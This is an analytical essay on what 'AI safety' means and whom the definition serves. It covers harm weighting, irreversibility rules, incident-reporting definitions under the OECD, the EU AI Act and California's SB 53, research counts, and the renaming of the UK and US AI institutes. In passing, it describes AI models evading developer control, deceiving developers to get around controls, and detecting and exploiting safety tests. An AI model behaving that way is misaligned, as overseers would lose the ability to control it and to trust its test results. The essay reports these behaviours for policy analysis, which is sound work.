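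Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save, so the ship shouldn't have any. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis might be wrong. One could try to estimate the chance of that. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is badly wrong and the ship is no safer than an ordinary one, lifeboats may well be worth their price. But the one in 1,000 is a guess, and the engineer didn't need it to be sure that the ship should have lifeboats.

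This matters more for the broader kinds of AI safety than for the chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ecosystems, the climate and the world economy as having so many interacting parts that they are unpredictable in practice. A single standard of safety would have to compare a well-measured rate of missed heart attacks with a rough guess about harm to a river.

Stating the parameters removes the contradictions. Answering "how much?" settles whether the speaker means no risk or low risk. Accounting for uncertainty requires an eighth question, "how sure must we be?", which Baldwin didn't ask. The hospital's board could require 95% confidence that there will be at most 10 injuries a year. The well-tested chatbot would pass, and the other would need more tests.

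But this replaces the ordinary word "safe" more than it clarifies it. A patient who reads "safe" on a screen will not supply the eight answers, and may well assume that the chatbot can't hurt her. The answers also depend on more than measurement, so two committees can each state their parameters precisely and still reach opposite conclusions.

### Comparing two systems

Clear parameters also don't show which of two systems is safer overall. Suppose a government is choosing between two AI systems, and experts have scored the harm each would do on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst they can imagine). The scores in this example are invented.

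| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| User injury | 20 | 50 |
| Democratic harm | 60 | 20 |
| Ecological harm | 20 | 40 |
| Average, all three equal | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Average, democratic harm counting double | 40.0 | 32.5 |

A is safer for users and rivers, and B is safer for elections. Which is safer overall depends on a decision about how much each kind of harm matters. A is slightly safer if all harms count equally, and B is clearly safer if harm to democracy counts double.

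The result of weighting the scores equally depends on how the experts built their scales. If they had imagined a much worse ecological disaster as their 100, both ecological scores might have been half as high, and the two systems would have tied at 30. Averaging also lets good scores offset a terrible one. A system that scored 100 for user injury and zero for everything else would average 33.3, the same as A.

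The scores also leave out benefits. KTH's *New article* (2017) summarises a paper in which Hansson explored the problems of weighing risks against each other without considering the benefits that come with them. B's score of 50 is misleading if B injures more people because it treats patients nobody else would.

Some people who work on extinction risk would reject weights and give catastrophe strict priority. They would choose the system with the lower chance of catastrophe and use other harms only to break ties. This avoids deciding how many injuries equal a coup. But precise estimates would almost never tie, so a system that was one part in a billion less likely to cause a catastrophe would win even if it injured thousands more people every year.

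Baldwin criticises similar claims that security comes before every other goal. Prehistoric people may have lived in caves for security, he writes, but they accepted some danger by going out for food and water. If reducing one danger always came first, and nobody could reduce it to zero, people would never start spending on anything else.

The obvious repair is to treat small differences in the chance of catastrophe as ties. This can produce an outright contradiction. Suppose differences of one in a million or less don't count:

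| | System C | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, per million | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Other harm | 10 | 20 | 30 |

C beats D, because they tie on risk of catastrophe and C causes less harm of other kinds. D beats E for the same reason. But E beats C, because the gap of two in a million in their risk of catastrophe is too big to ignore. Whichever system the government picks, the rule ranks another above it.

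A fixed cut-off avoids the loop. If every chance below five in a million counts as acceptable, all three systems tie and C wins. The government then has to define catastrophe. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* discusses a precautionary rule that applies only to "fatal" outcomes and quotes Peterson's view that the boundary can be vague, with some outcomes neither fatal nor non-fatal. A vague boundary may be fine in a formal argument, but it is more of a problem when the category overrides everything else, because supporters of each cause will want their own worst case, such as a stolen election or a dead river, to count as a catastrophe.

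A fixed cut-off for catastrophe is already a minimum standard, and a government could set one for each kind of harm. With a limit of 50 on each of the three scores, A fails because it scores 60 for democratic harm, and B just passes. Nobody has to compare an injury with a vote, and keeping a river clean can't make up for damaging an election. Rockström and colleagues' planetary boundaries work this way, with a separate limit for each process.

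Minimum standards have drawbacks too. A system that scores 50 passes and one that scores 51 fails, though the experts can't measure that finely, and the standards don't rank the systems that pass. If the government also lowered the limit for user injury to 40, both systems would fail, and it would have to relax a limit or use neither system. Still, minimum standards seem the best of the three methods for deciding what counts as safe. The government could then use weights to help choose among the systems that pass, where a mistake in the weights would do less damage.

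### When one kind of safety reduces another

Separate limits work less well when meeting one requires breaking another. Suppose a company scans and stores every conversation with its chatbot to catch people planning attacks. Of its 100 million users, 100 are planning one. The scanner catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users.

That produces about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one in 1,100 of the people it flags is planning an attack. Finding those 90 people still matters a great deal, since a single attack could kill many people. But the company now also holds a record of what journalists, opposition politicians and frightened patients have asked in private. A government could demand those records before an election, or a thief could steal them. Some patients will also stop describing embarrassing symptoms.

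The scanner makes the public safer from attackers but less safe from whoever controls the records, so it isn't simply an improvement in safety under a definition that covers both misuse and democracy. The company could reduce the conflict by deleting unflagged conversations within a day or requiring a court order for the rest, but keeping records for less time would make attacks that are planned slowly and carefully harder to detect.

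Similar conflicts arise inside the models. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* notes that making a model more transparent helps developers find accidental faults but can also show attackers where it is weak. Training a model hard against attacks can make it less accurate or less fair for ordinary users.

### Irreversibility as the common idea

One way to avoid adding up different harms is to find one feature that makes them all safety issues, and Shu and Wei propose irreversibility. They define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing code that copies itself.

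Shu and Wei would enforce safety with three rules. AI systems may not make irreversible decisions on their own authority. They may not directly control critical resources such as weapons, energy systems or large computing clusters. They also may not expand their own powers faster than a small fixed rate without outside approval. Shu and Wei present a theorem that these rules keep humans in control without anyone having to prove that an AI is always right. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, since the rules already reserve the decisive powers for humans. Shu and Wei also point out, as Critch did about extinction, that very small risks add up over many actions.

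The idea is appealing because it connects human extinction, a dictatorship that nobody can remove and the loss of the wetland's only snail species. It also explains why people who fear extinction want stricter standards than a hospital does.

A definition of AI safety that covers only irreversible harm leaves out serious harms that people can reverse. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops benefit payments to 50,000 families. They go hungry for a month before the agency finds the fault and pays everyone back with interest. On a strict reading, the fault wasn't a safety matter because the agency could restore the money, which is hard to believe. Defenders could answer that the families can't get that month back. But no one can get back time lost to any harm, so on this reading every harm is irreversible and the word "irreversible" adds nothing to the definition.

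Measuring irreversibility by the cost of reversal makes it a matter of degree. This helps with borderline cases but not with this one, because repaying the families may cost little compared with what they suffered. Many irreversible changes are also harmless or good, such as the eradication of smallpox, which most people hope will never be reversed.

The three boundaries also miss some of the harms the idea seemed to unite. In the referendum example, the AI assistant only gives advice and makes no decisions, but it could still change the result of a close vote. In the river example, human managers choose to drain the wetland, so no AI exceeds its authority. Irreversibility is a good reason to treat a harm as more serious and to require a human signature before some decisions, but as a definition it includes too much or too little, depending on how strictly it is read.

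### Essentially contested concepts

Perhaps nobody will ever find the correct definition of AI safety. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that neither argument nor evidence can settle which version is right, even though the disputes are genuine. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

Baldwin doubted that security was an essentially contested concept, for two reasons. Gallie required such a concept to express approval, as "champion" does in sport, but one country can be more secure than another without being better. Gallie also required real debate, in which each side knows that others use the concept differently and defends its own version. Baldwin found that security scholars mostly neglected to define the word. He thought their concept was confused, and that calling it essentially contested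 gave them an excuse not to clarify it.

AI safety meets these two conditions better than security did. Calling a product safe is praise, and people now argue openly about the definition. But Gallie also required the rival versions to descend from a shared original example whose authority everyone accepts. This requirement distinguishes one contested concept from two concepts that share a name. The parties to the AI dispute don't agree on an original example, since Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering while others start from superintelligence. By Gallie's test, then, some of them may be talking about different things. Separate names would help in that case, though they wouldn't resolve a dispute over an essentially contested concept.

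Even if AI safety passed every test, Baldwin's advice would still apply, because anyone who joins such a dispute has to state their own version as clearly as possible. A hospital can do that for its chatbot by answering the questions in the table. It is harder to do for elections, because democracy was one of Gallie's examples, and people who agree on every other row of the table may never agree on which values an election should protect.

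## Which harms get counted

When a newspaper reports that an AI system has hurt someone, people who keep records of AI harms need a rule for whether to record it, even without agreement on what an election should protect. As of July 2025, no definition of an AI "incident" was generally accepted, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Five rules for which harms to count show how much the choices differ. Three come from the OECD, the AI Incident Database, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which collect or analyse reports of harm. The other two are in laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

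### Lists of harms

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that advises its members on policy, has the broadest rule. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to one of these harms:

- injury or damage to health, including mental health
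- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. This definition is broader than the one engineers use, because it includes near misses as well as dangerous states of a system.

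The list names the environment but not democracy. Perset and Aranda put harm to democratic processes under critical infrastructure in countries that treat elections as infrastructure, and under harm to communities elsewhere. They put disinformation under human rights. Anyone totalling the damage to democracy would therefore have to search three of the four categories.

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list of harms. In the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, which Perset and Aranda reproduce, an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list omits harm to communities, which is where the OECD puts damage to democracy if a country doesn't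 treat elections as infrastructure. The word "irreversible" also excludes temporary disruption. If an AI system blacked out a city for two days, the power cut itself wouldn't qualify, although any deaths it caused would.

### How closely AI must be involved

The AI Incident Database is a public archive, mostly of news reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record public claims and don't rule on whether they are true. To decide whether AI was involved closely enough, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

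CSET applies a similar test. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) require a harm to be "directly linked to the behavior of an AI system". In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff hadn't set its brakes properly after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as an AI harm, because the train's AI played no part in the crash. They do count a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after its software struggled to classify people crossing outside a marked crossing. A system safety engineer would want to study both crashes, since the arrangement of people and machines failed in Delhi too.

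Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible harms, such as environmental damage, from intangible ones, such as damage to democratic norms. An outsider can observe and verify a tangible harm. The people who coded incidents for CSET disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football match in 2020 kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some readers might see that as an inconvenience and others as emotional distress.

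When CSET applied its framework to the AI Incident Database, it recorded whether a tangible harm had happened or was only a risk. It didn't do this for intangible harms because the two were too hard to tell apart. A count of harms to democratic norms based on that coding would mix actual harms with risks.

Near misses are also awkward to count. Atherton and McGregor count one only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but if the robot detects its own fault and stops, it usually isn't.

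If the hospital's triage chatbot tells a woman having a stroke to wait, and her brother fetches a doctor, that is clearly a near harm. The case is less clear if the nurse on duty catches the mistake, because the database's definition of an AI system can include human operators, and the nurse could count as a safeguard that worked as planned. A hospital with good safeguards might then have very few near harms on record, even if its chatbot was often wrong.

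### California's threshold

SB 53 covers far fewer cases. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, gives the text as enacted. The law concerns general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of three things:

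- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

An early analysis for the California State Assembly put the number of victims needed for a harm to count at more than 100, and the final law lowered it to more than 50.

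Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, so the thresholds apply. Two others require only one death or injury, caused either by loss of control of a model or by someone stealing, altering or gaining access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The last kind, which requires no victim, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

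### Three events under five rules

Three invented events show how much the rules differ. In the first, a man spends weeks talking about suicide with a chatbot, which encourages him, and he takes his own life. In the second, a group posts 300 fake videos of a candidate in the week before a vote, and nobody knows whether they changed the result. In the third, the data centre by the river draws water for a year, as its designers intended, and dries out a wetland. The verdicts are interpretations of the rules, and some are debatable.

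| Rule | Chatbot and a user's death | Deepfakes before a vote | A year of water use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | Yes, as harm to health | Yes, as disinformation or harm to communities | Probably, as a "series of events" that harms the environment |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, even if the link is only alleged | Yes, if a source documents a consequence, such as an official complaint | Probably an "issue" and not an incident |
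| CSET "AI harm" | Yes, if he would have lived without the chatbot's encouragement | Yes, as intangible harm | Probably not, because cooling isn't the AI's behaviour |
| AI Act "serious incident" | Yes, if the chatbot led to the death | Only if it breaches fundamental-rights obligations or irreversibly disrupts infrastructure | Probably not, because nothing malfunctioned |
| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | No | No | No |

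The death fails SB 53's test for two reasons. California treats deliberately encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder, and SB 53 doesn't list it. One death is also far below the law's threshold, and if 60 users died the same way after 60 separate conversations, they would probably count as 60 incidents with one death each. The deepfakes fail because a false belief about a candidate isn't an injury or a loss of property, and the wetland fails partly because nobody owns it.

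The column on water has the fewest clear answers, although most of these rules list the environment. Naming ecosystems helps little if the rule also requires a malfunction or a particular kind of AI behaviour.

### Single incidents, deaths and dollars

A rule that counts incidents also needs a way to tell where one ends and the next begins, but SB 53 doesn't define "single incident". Suppose AI agents steal $50 million from each of 25 banks over a month, with no human supervising them. The total of $1.25 billion passes the law's damage threshold if investigators treat the thefts as one operation, but none comes close if they treat each theft separately.

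The AI Incident Database has a milder version of this problem. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a coordinated campaign as one incident and add separate records for parts that have their own victim, date or consequence, but tell them not to create one for every post. The 300 fake videos might therefore produce one record or half a dozen, depending on how journalists covered them.

Harms that build up slowly may never produce an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called the database's definition of an incident "eventy". Two years after its public launch, the database had a backlog of reports that described real concerns but no qualifying event. It now has a second category, "issues", for harms that have not yet happened or been detected. Editors also use this category for studies that find a statistical pattern without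 identifying particular cases.

This affects the larger harms most. The AI assistant shifted a referendum by putting the "yes" arguments first in millions of accurate answers, and no single conversation was an incident. Even if a researcher proved that it had changed the result, the finding might still be filed as an issue. The OECD's definition suits such cases better because it includes a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda say that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. But they leave each country to decide what counts as serious.

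SB 53's thresholds are defensible because the law is meant to give early warning of a few severe dangers. An emergency office that received every complaint about a chatbot might miss a report of one of those dangers. The risk is that people will use the results as a general measure of safety. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. The first summary could list no incidents even if AI had contributed to suicides, deepfakes or damage to wetlands.

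### What the International AI Safety Report dropped

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest documented case of a definition changing what an official body covers. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The treatment of other subjects also changed.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
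|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
| Human autonomy | No section of its own | Systemic risk |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Systemic risk | No section of its own |
| Unequal access to AI research between countries | Systemic risk | No section of its own |
| Environment, privacy and copyright | Systemic risks | Outside the focus |
| Bias | Malfunction | Outside the focus |
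| Manipulation of opinion | Malicious use | Malicious use |

The list of systemic risks went from six to two, one of which is new. Ecosystems no longer have their own section. Threats to democracy are still covered, mainly as deliberate manipulation, although the section on human autonomy could cover people who rely on AI without anyone trying to mislead them.

In his foreword, Yoshua Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation. His reasons for it are that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations General Assembly set up this 40-member panel in 2025. The report also cites the Bletchley Declaration's separate treatment of frontier risks.

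These reasons concern who should do the work. They don't imply that bias or water use is harmless, or even that it isn't a safety matter. In another foreword to the same edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for his country and the Global South, AI safety "is closely tied to inclusion". But the report is still titled as one on AI safety, and a busy official could easily mistake its table of contents for a complete list of the risks.

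The narrowing removed four subjects from the report's focus within about a year, but that doesn't show that governments did less about them. To find out, someone would have to compare what officials did before and after, and check whether the UN panel had taken up those subjects.

### Counting research papers

Counts of what researchers study also depend heavily on definitions. For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro collected papers from ten computing conferences held between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted 69,290 of them by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers at 6.0%.

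For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences over the same years, using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that didn't belong. The two studies ended up with almost the same number of papers but divided them very differently.

| Study | Papers kept | Safety | Ethics | Mixed |
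|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap!* | 6,442 | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| *Whose Safety?* | 6,408 | 2,182 | 4,226 | Not used |

The fields appear equal in size in the first study, but ethics is nearly twice as large in the second. The studies cover overlapping but not identical sets of conferences, which explains part of the difference. Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's and found their own safety category narrower, because theirs left out robustness and explainability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review counted as safety research many papers on noisy data and outliers that Silva and Oduro would put in a separate reliability category.

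Silva and Oduro report that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The gap is probably real, but their coding rule exaggerates it. Mentioning catastrophic risk alone didn't count as mentioning harm to people, so an abstract about stopping a model from helping someone start an epidemic might not have counted.

Their evidence on race is stronger because they recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its field. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that tools for filtering toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Those tools are usually part of safety work, but the researchers described the harm as a matter of ethics.

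Democracy and ecosystems hardly feature in either field. Silva and Oduro's 19 safety topics include neither. Among the 4,226 ethics papers, 187 were mainly about misinformation and public discourse, and 33 mainly about environmental and societal impact. These numbers understate how much research exists, because each paper could have only one main topic and people who study rivers or elections rarely publish at computing conferences. Still, someone who learned about AI safety from these conferences would probably see very little of that research.

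Roytburg and Miller examined whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They linked researchers who had written papers together and found that 83% of the links joined people in the same field. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 17% could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 22% when the field labels were shuffled at random. There is a divide between the fields, though not a huge one by this measure.

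They also stress how few people connect safety and ethics, since 88% of the shortest routes between the two fields pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. But the figure was still 86% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and not from the split between the fields. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. Co-authorship links also can't show who reads whose work.

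The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in 2024, counts the risks named in published lists rather than counting papers. Its first version gathered 777 risks from 43 documents. About three-quarters of the documents covered failures and limitations of AI systems, and nearly as many covered "socioeconomic and environmental harms". That category includes inequality and job losses, so a document could count towards it without discussing ecosystems. These shares measure how often authors list a risk, so a risk that ten authors copied from one another would look more important than one that a single author had discovered.

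### What companies and benchmarks count

Silva and Oduro report that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They found two that address discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a review by an independent ethics committee. The Canadian company Cohere's framework covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory results.

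Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and so which research gets published. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and one of their results doesn't fit it well. Only 1.3% of the safety papers, those they classed as work on catastrophic risk, were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, which are much closer to what the frameworks cover. Companies may do that research and publish it in preprints or industry reports, which the study left out.

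Another problem is that scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, can reflect general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that more capable models did better on many of the benchmarks. A test of whether a model gives truthful answers, for example, partly measures how much the model knows. A company could then report progress on safety just by training a bigger model. Silva and Oduro cite this result as a reason to exclude general improvements in reliability from their safety category.

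The models in that study are now old, and the correlations may have changed. A newer problem affects even well-designed benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A good score might mean that a model is safer, more capable, or able to detect a test.

### Reading the totals

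None of these counts measures how much harm AI does. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without knowing how many people were exposed. Suppose one chatbot has 40 recorded incidents and a billion users, while another has 10 incidents and 50 million users. The first has four times as many incidents but only a fifth as many per user. Even the per-user comparison fails if journalists write about the first chatbot every day and ignore the second.

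Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database in March 2023 were in English. They also noted that incidents rose steeply in both the database and a similar archive, but the totals differed widely, probably because the definitions and collection methods differed. The rise could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that reporters have become more interested in it. Atherton and McGregor add that a company's totals can change without any new incident when an editor merges two duplicate entries for the company.

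A broader definition doesn't fix gaps in the sources. The OECD also runs an incident monitor. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that the monitor collects reports from public sources, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that it uses the same broad definitions. Those definitions probably cover the dried-out wetland, but the monitor can count it only after somebody notices that the water has gone, traces the loss to a data centre and publishes the story.

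## Who gets authority and money

A government can pay someone to look for harms such as a dried-out wetland instead of waiting for a journalist to find them. It then has to specify which harms to look for, so a definition of AI safety becomes part of a job description. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from the names. Comparing the institutes' work before and after the change gives some idea of how much the word affects what they do.

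### What Britain's institute dropped and kept

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute a broad mission, "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute planned to evaluate whether AI systems could help attackers, how strong their safeguards were, whether people could lose control of them, and what "societal impacts" they had. These impacts included privacy, manipulation, systemic discrimination and "impacts on democracy and trust in institutions". Possible research projects included platforms for the public to take part in training models and assessing risks. Ecosystems weren't among the evaluation priorities.

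The institute had little formal authority. It wasn't a regulator, it took no responsibility for decisions to release models, and it didn't intend to certify any system as "safe".

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but also quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had never focused on bias. Kyle (2025) took that position in a written statement to Parliament ten days later, saying that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on".

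That is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's first priorities. In February 2024 the institute also described a test in which language models gave career advice to imaginary young people, and the advice varied with their parents' wealth. Freedom of speech, however, was not a founding priority, so that part of the announcement ruled out work the institute hadn't planned.

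In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports remedies for discrimination by AI. The government launched that scheme in 2023 with up to £400,000. The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by a comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The institute had probably spent only a little of its money on bias, and the smaller scheme may have suited the subject better. But moving a subject to another programme preserves the work only if enough money moves with it.

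UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the rebrand "disappointing". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) cites the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI.

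The institute's later work is broader than its new name suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk areas. Four fit the name fairly well: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, and autonomous systems that act without proper human oversight. The other two are Human Influence, which covers manipulation, emotional attachment to chatbots, and subtle influence "for commercial or political ends", and Societal Resilience, which covers overreliance on AI, job losses, unstable markets and failures in national infrastructure. The institute added Societal Resilience in 2025, taking on more systemic risks in the same year that it dropped "Safety" from its name.

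The AI Security Institute explains why it set up the resilience team by citing problems that few people would call matters of national security: chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that undermine learning in schools.

| Subject | Founding plan, 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Priority | Priority |
| Loss of control | Priority | Priority |
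| Persuasion and manipulation | Priority | Kept, as Human Influence |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority | Left to other programmes |
| Privacy | Priority | Not a risk area of its own |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named in the evaluation priorities | New criminal misuse team |
| Dependence on AI across society | Possible research topic | New Societal Resilience team |
| Ecosystems | Not a priority | Not a risk area |

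The AI Security Institute also carried out Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults, which *Science* published after the renaming. The experiment doesn't fit well with the view in *The Conscience Fallacy* that the renaming marked a move from safety to security, because it measures what happens to people, not whether a model stays inside a boundary. The institute's researchers on autonomous systems use STPA, the hazard analysis from the hospital example.

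By October 2026 the institute was testing the latest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers were also considering strengthening a cyber security bill to cover loss of control, and looking at how organisations could report near misses.

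Here the word "security" may have made a practical difference. Ministers already had a cyber security bill, and it was fairly easy to argue that an AI agent evading human control belonged in it. The changes could one day require a hospital to report an agent that got round its controls, but probably not a triage chatbot that rated Black patients' pain as less urgent than white patients'.

### The American centre's two new names

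The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new description of its work left out individual rights. The centre would concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would assess foreign AI systems.

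Some advocates of AI regulation welcomed this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* praised the focus on security weaknesses and model evaluations, and asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority.

The next change was mostly in vocabulary. In September 2026 Trump officially renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing "commercial SI systems". The 2025 mission statement gave the centre the same role for "commercial AI systems". In this usage, "Super Intelligence"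 includes ordinary chatbots, not just an AI far more capable than any person.

The centre also went through larger changes that didn't involve a new name. By August 2026 it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

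Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or hide findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

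The centre is still publicly active. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people could do without it. But guidance on how to test a model can't replace test results, especially for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a bill that would write the federal AI security centre into law and authorise funding for it. A House committee advanced the bill in June. A legal basis would make the centre harder to close, but wouldn't by itself determine which harms it studies.

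### The NIST framework and the international network

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. It is unusually close to the broad view of AI harms, and its examples include harm to democratic participation, natural resources and the planet. But it treats safety as only one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as privacy and fairness, so it can cover elections and ecosystems without treating all of these harms as safety issues.

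In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A guide could still cover the underlying harms, since it can discuss democratic participation without the word "misinformation" and damage to the planet without the words "climate change". But the instruction could lead a firm that sells software to the federal government to leave water use out of its own list of risks as a precaution, even though nobody had asked it to.

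The government still took an interest in some misleading political claims. In autumn 2025 the renamed American centre tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. A researcher could reasonably describe that as misinformation research. It fitted the administration's concerns about China, while research on American politicians' false claims would have been less welcome.

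The international network of institutes changed its name too. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Kenya, Japan and the European Commission, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. At the launch, governments and foundations promised over $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

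The new name describes the members' methods rather than their purpose. That probably makes cooperation easier, because governments can agree on how to measure a model's ability to persuade people without agreeing on when persuasion harms a democracy. It also leaves each member free to decide which measurements to fund.

### What the money is for

Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants are one of the few public programmes with a name close to the broad idea of AI safety. The government announced £8.5 million for them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced the first 20 projects, each with a grant of up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. The money was for research on protecting infrastructure and "societal systems", such as finance, health care and transport, as they come to depend on AI.

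The same institute later raised considerably more for alignment research. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million from the government, companies and charities. By February 2026 it had £27 million, some of it from OpenAI.

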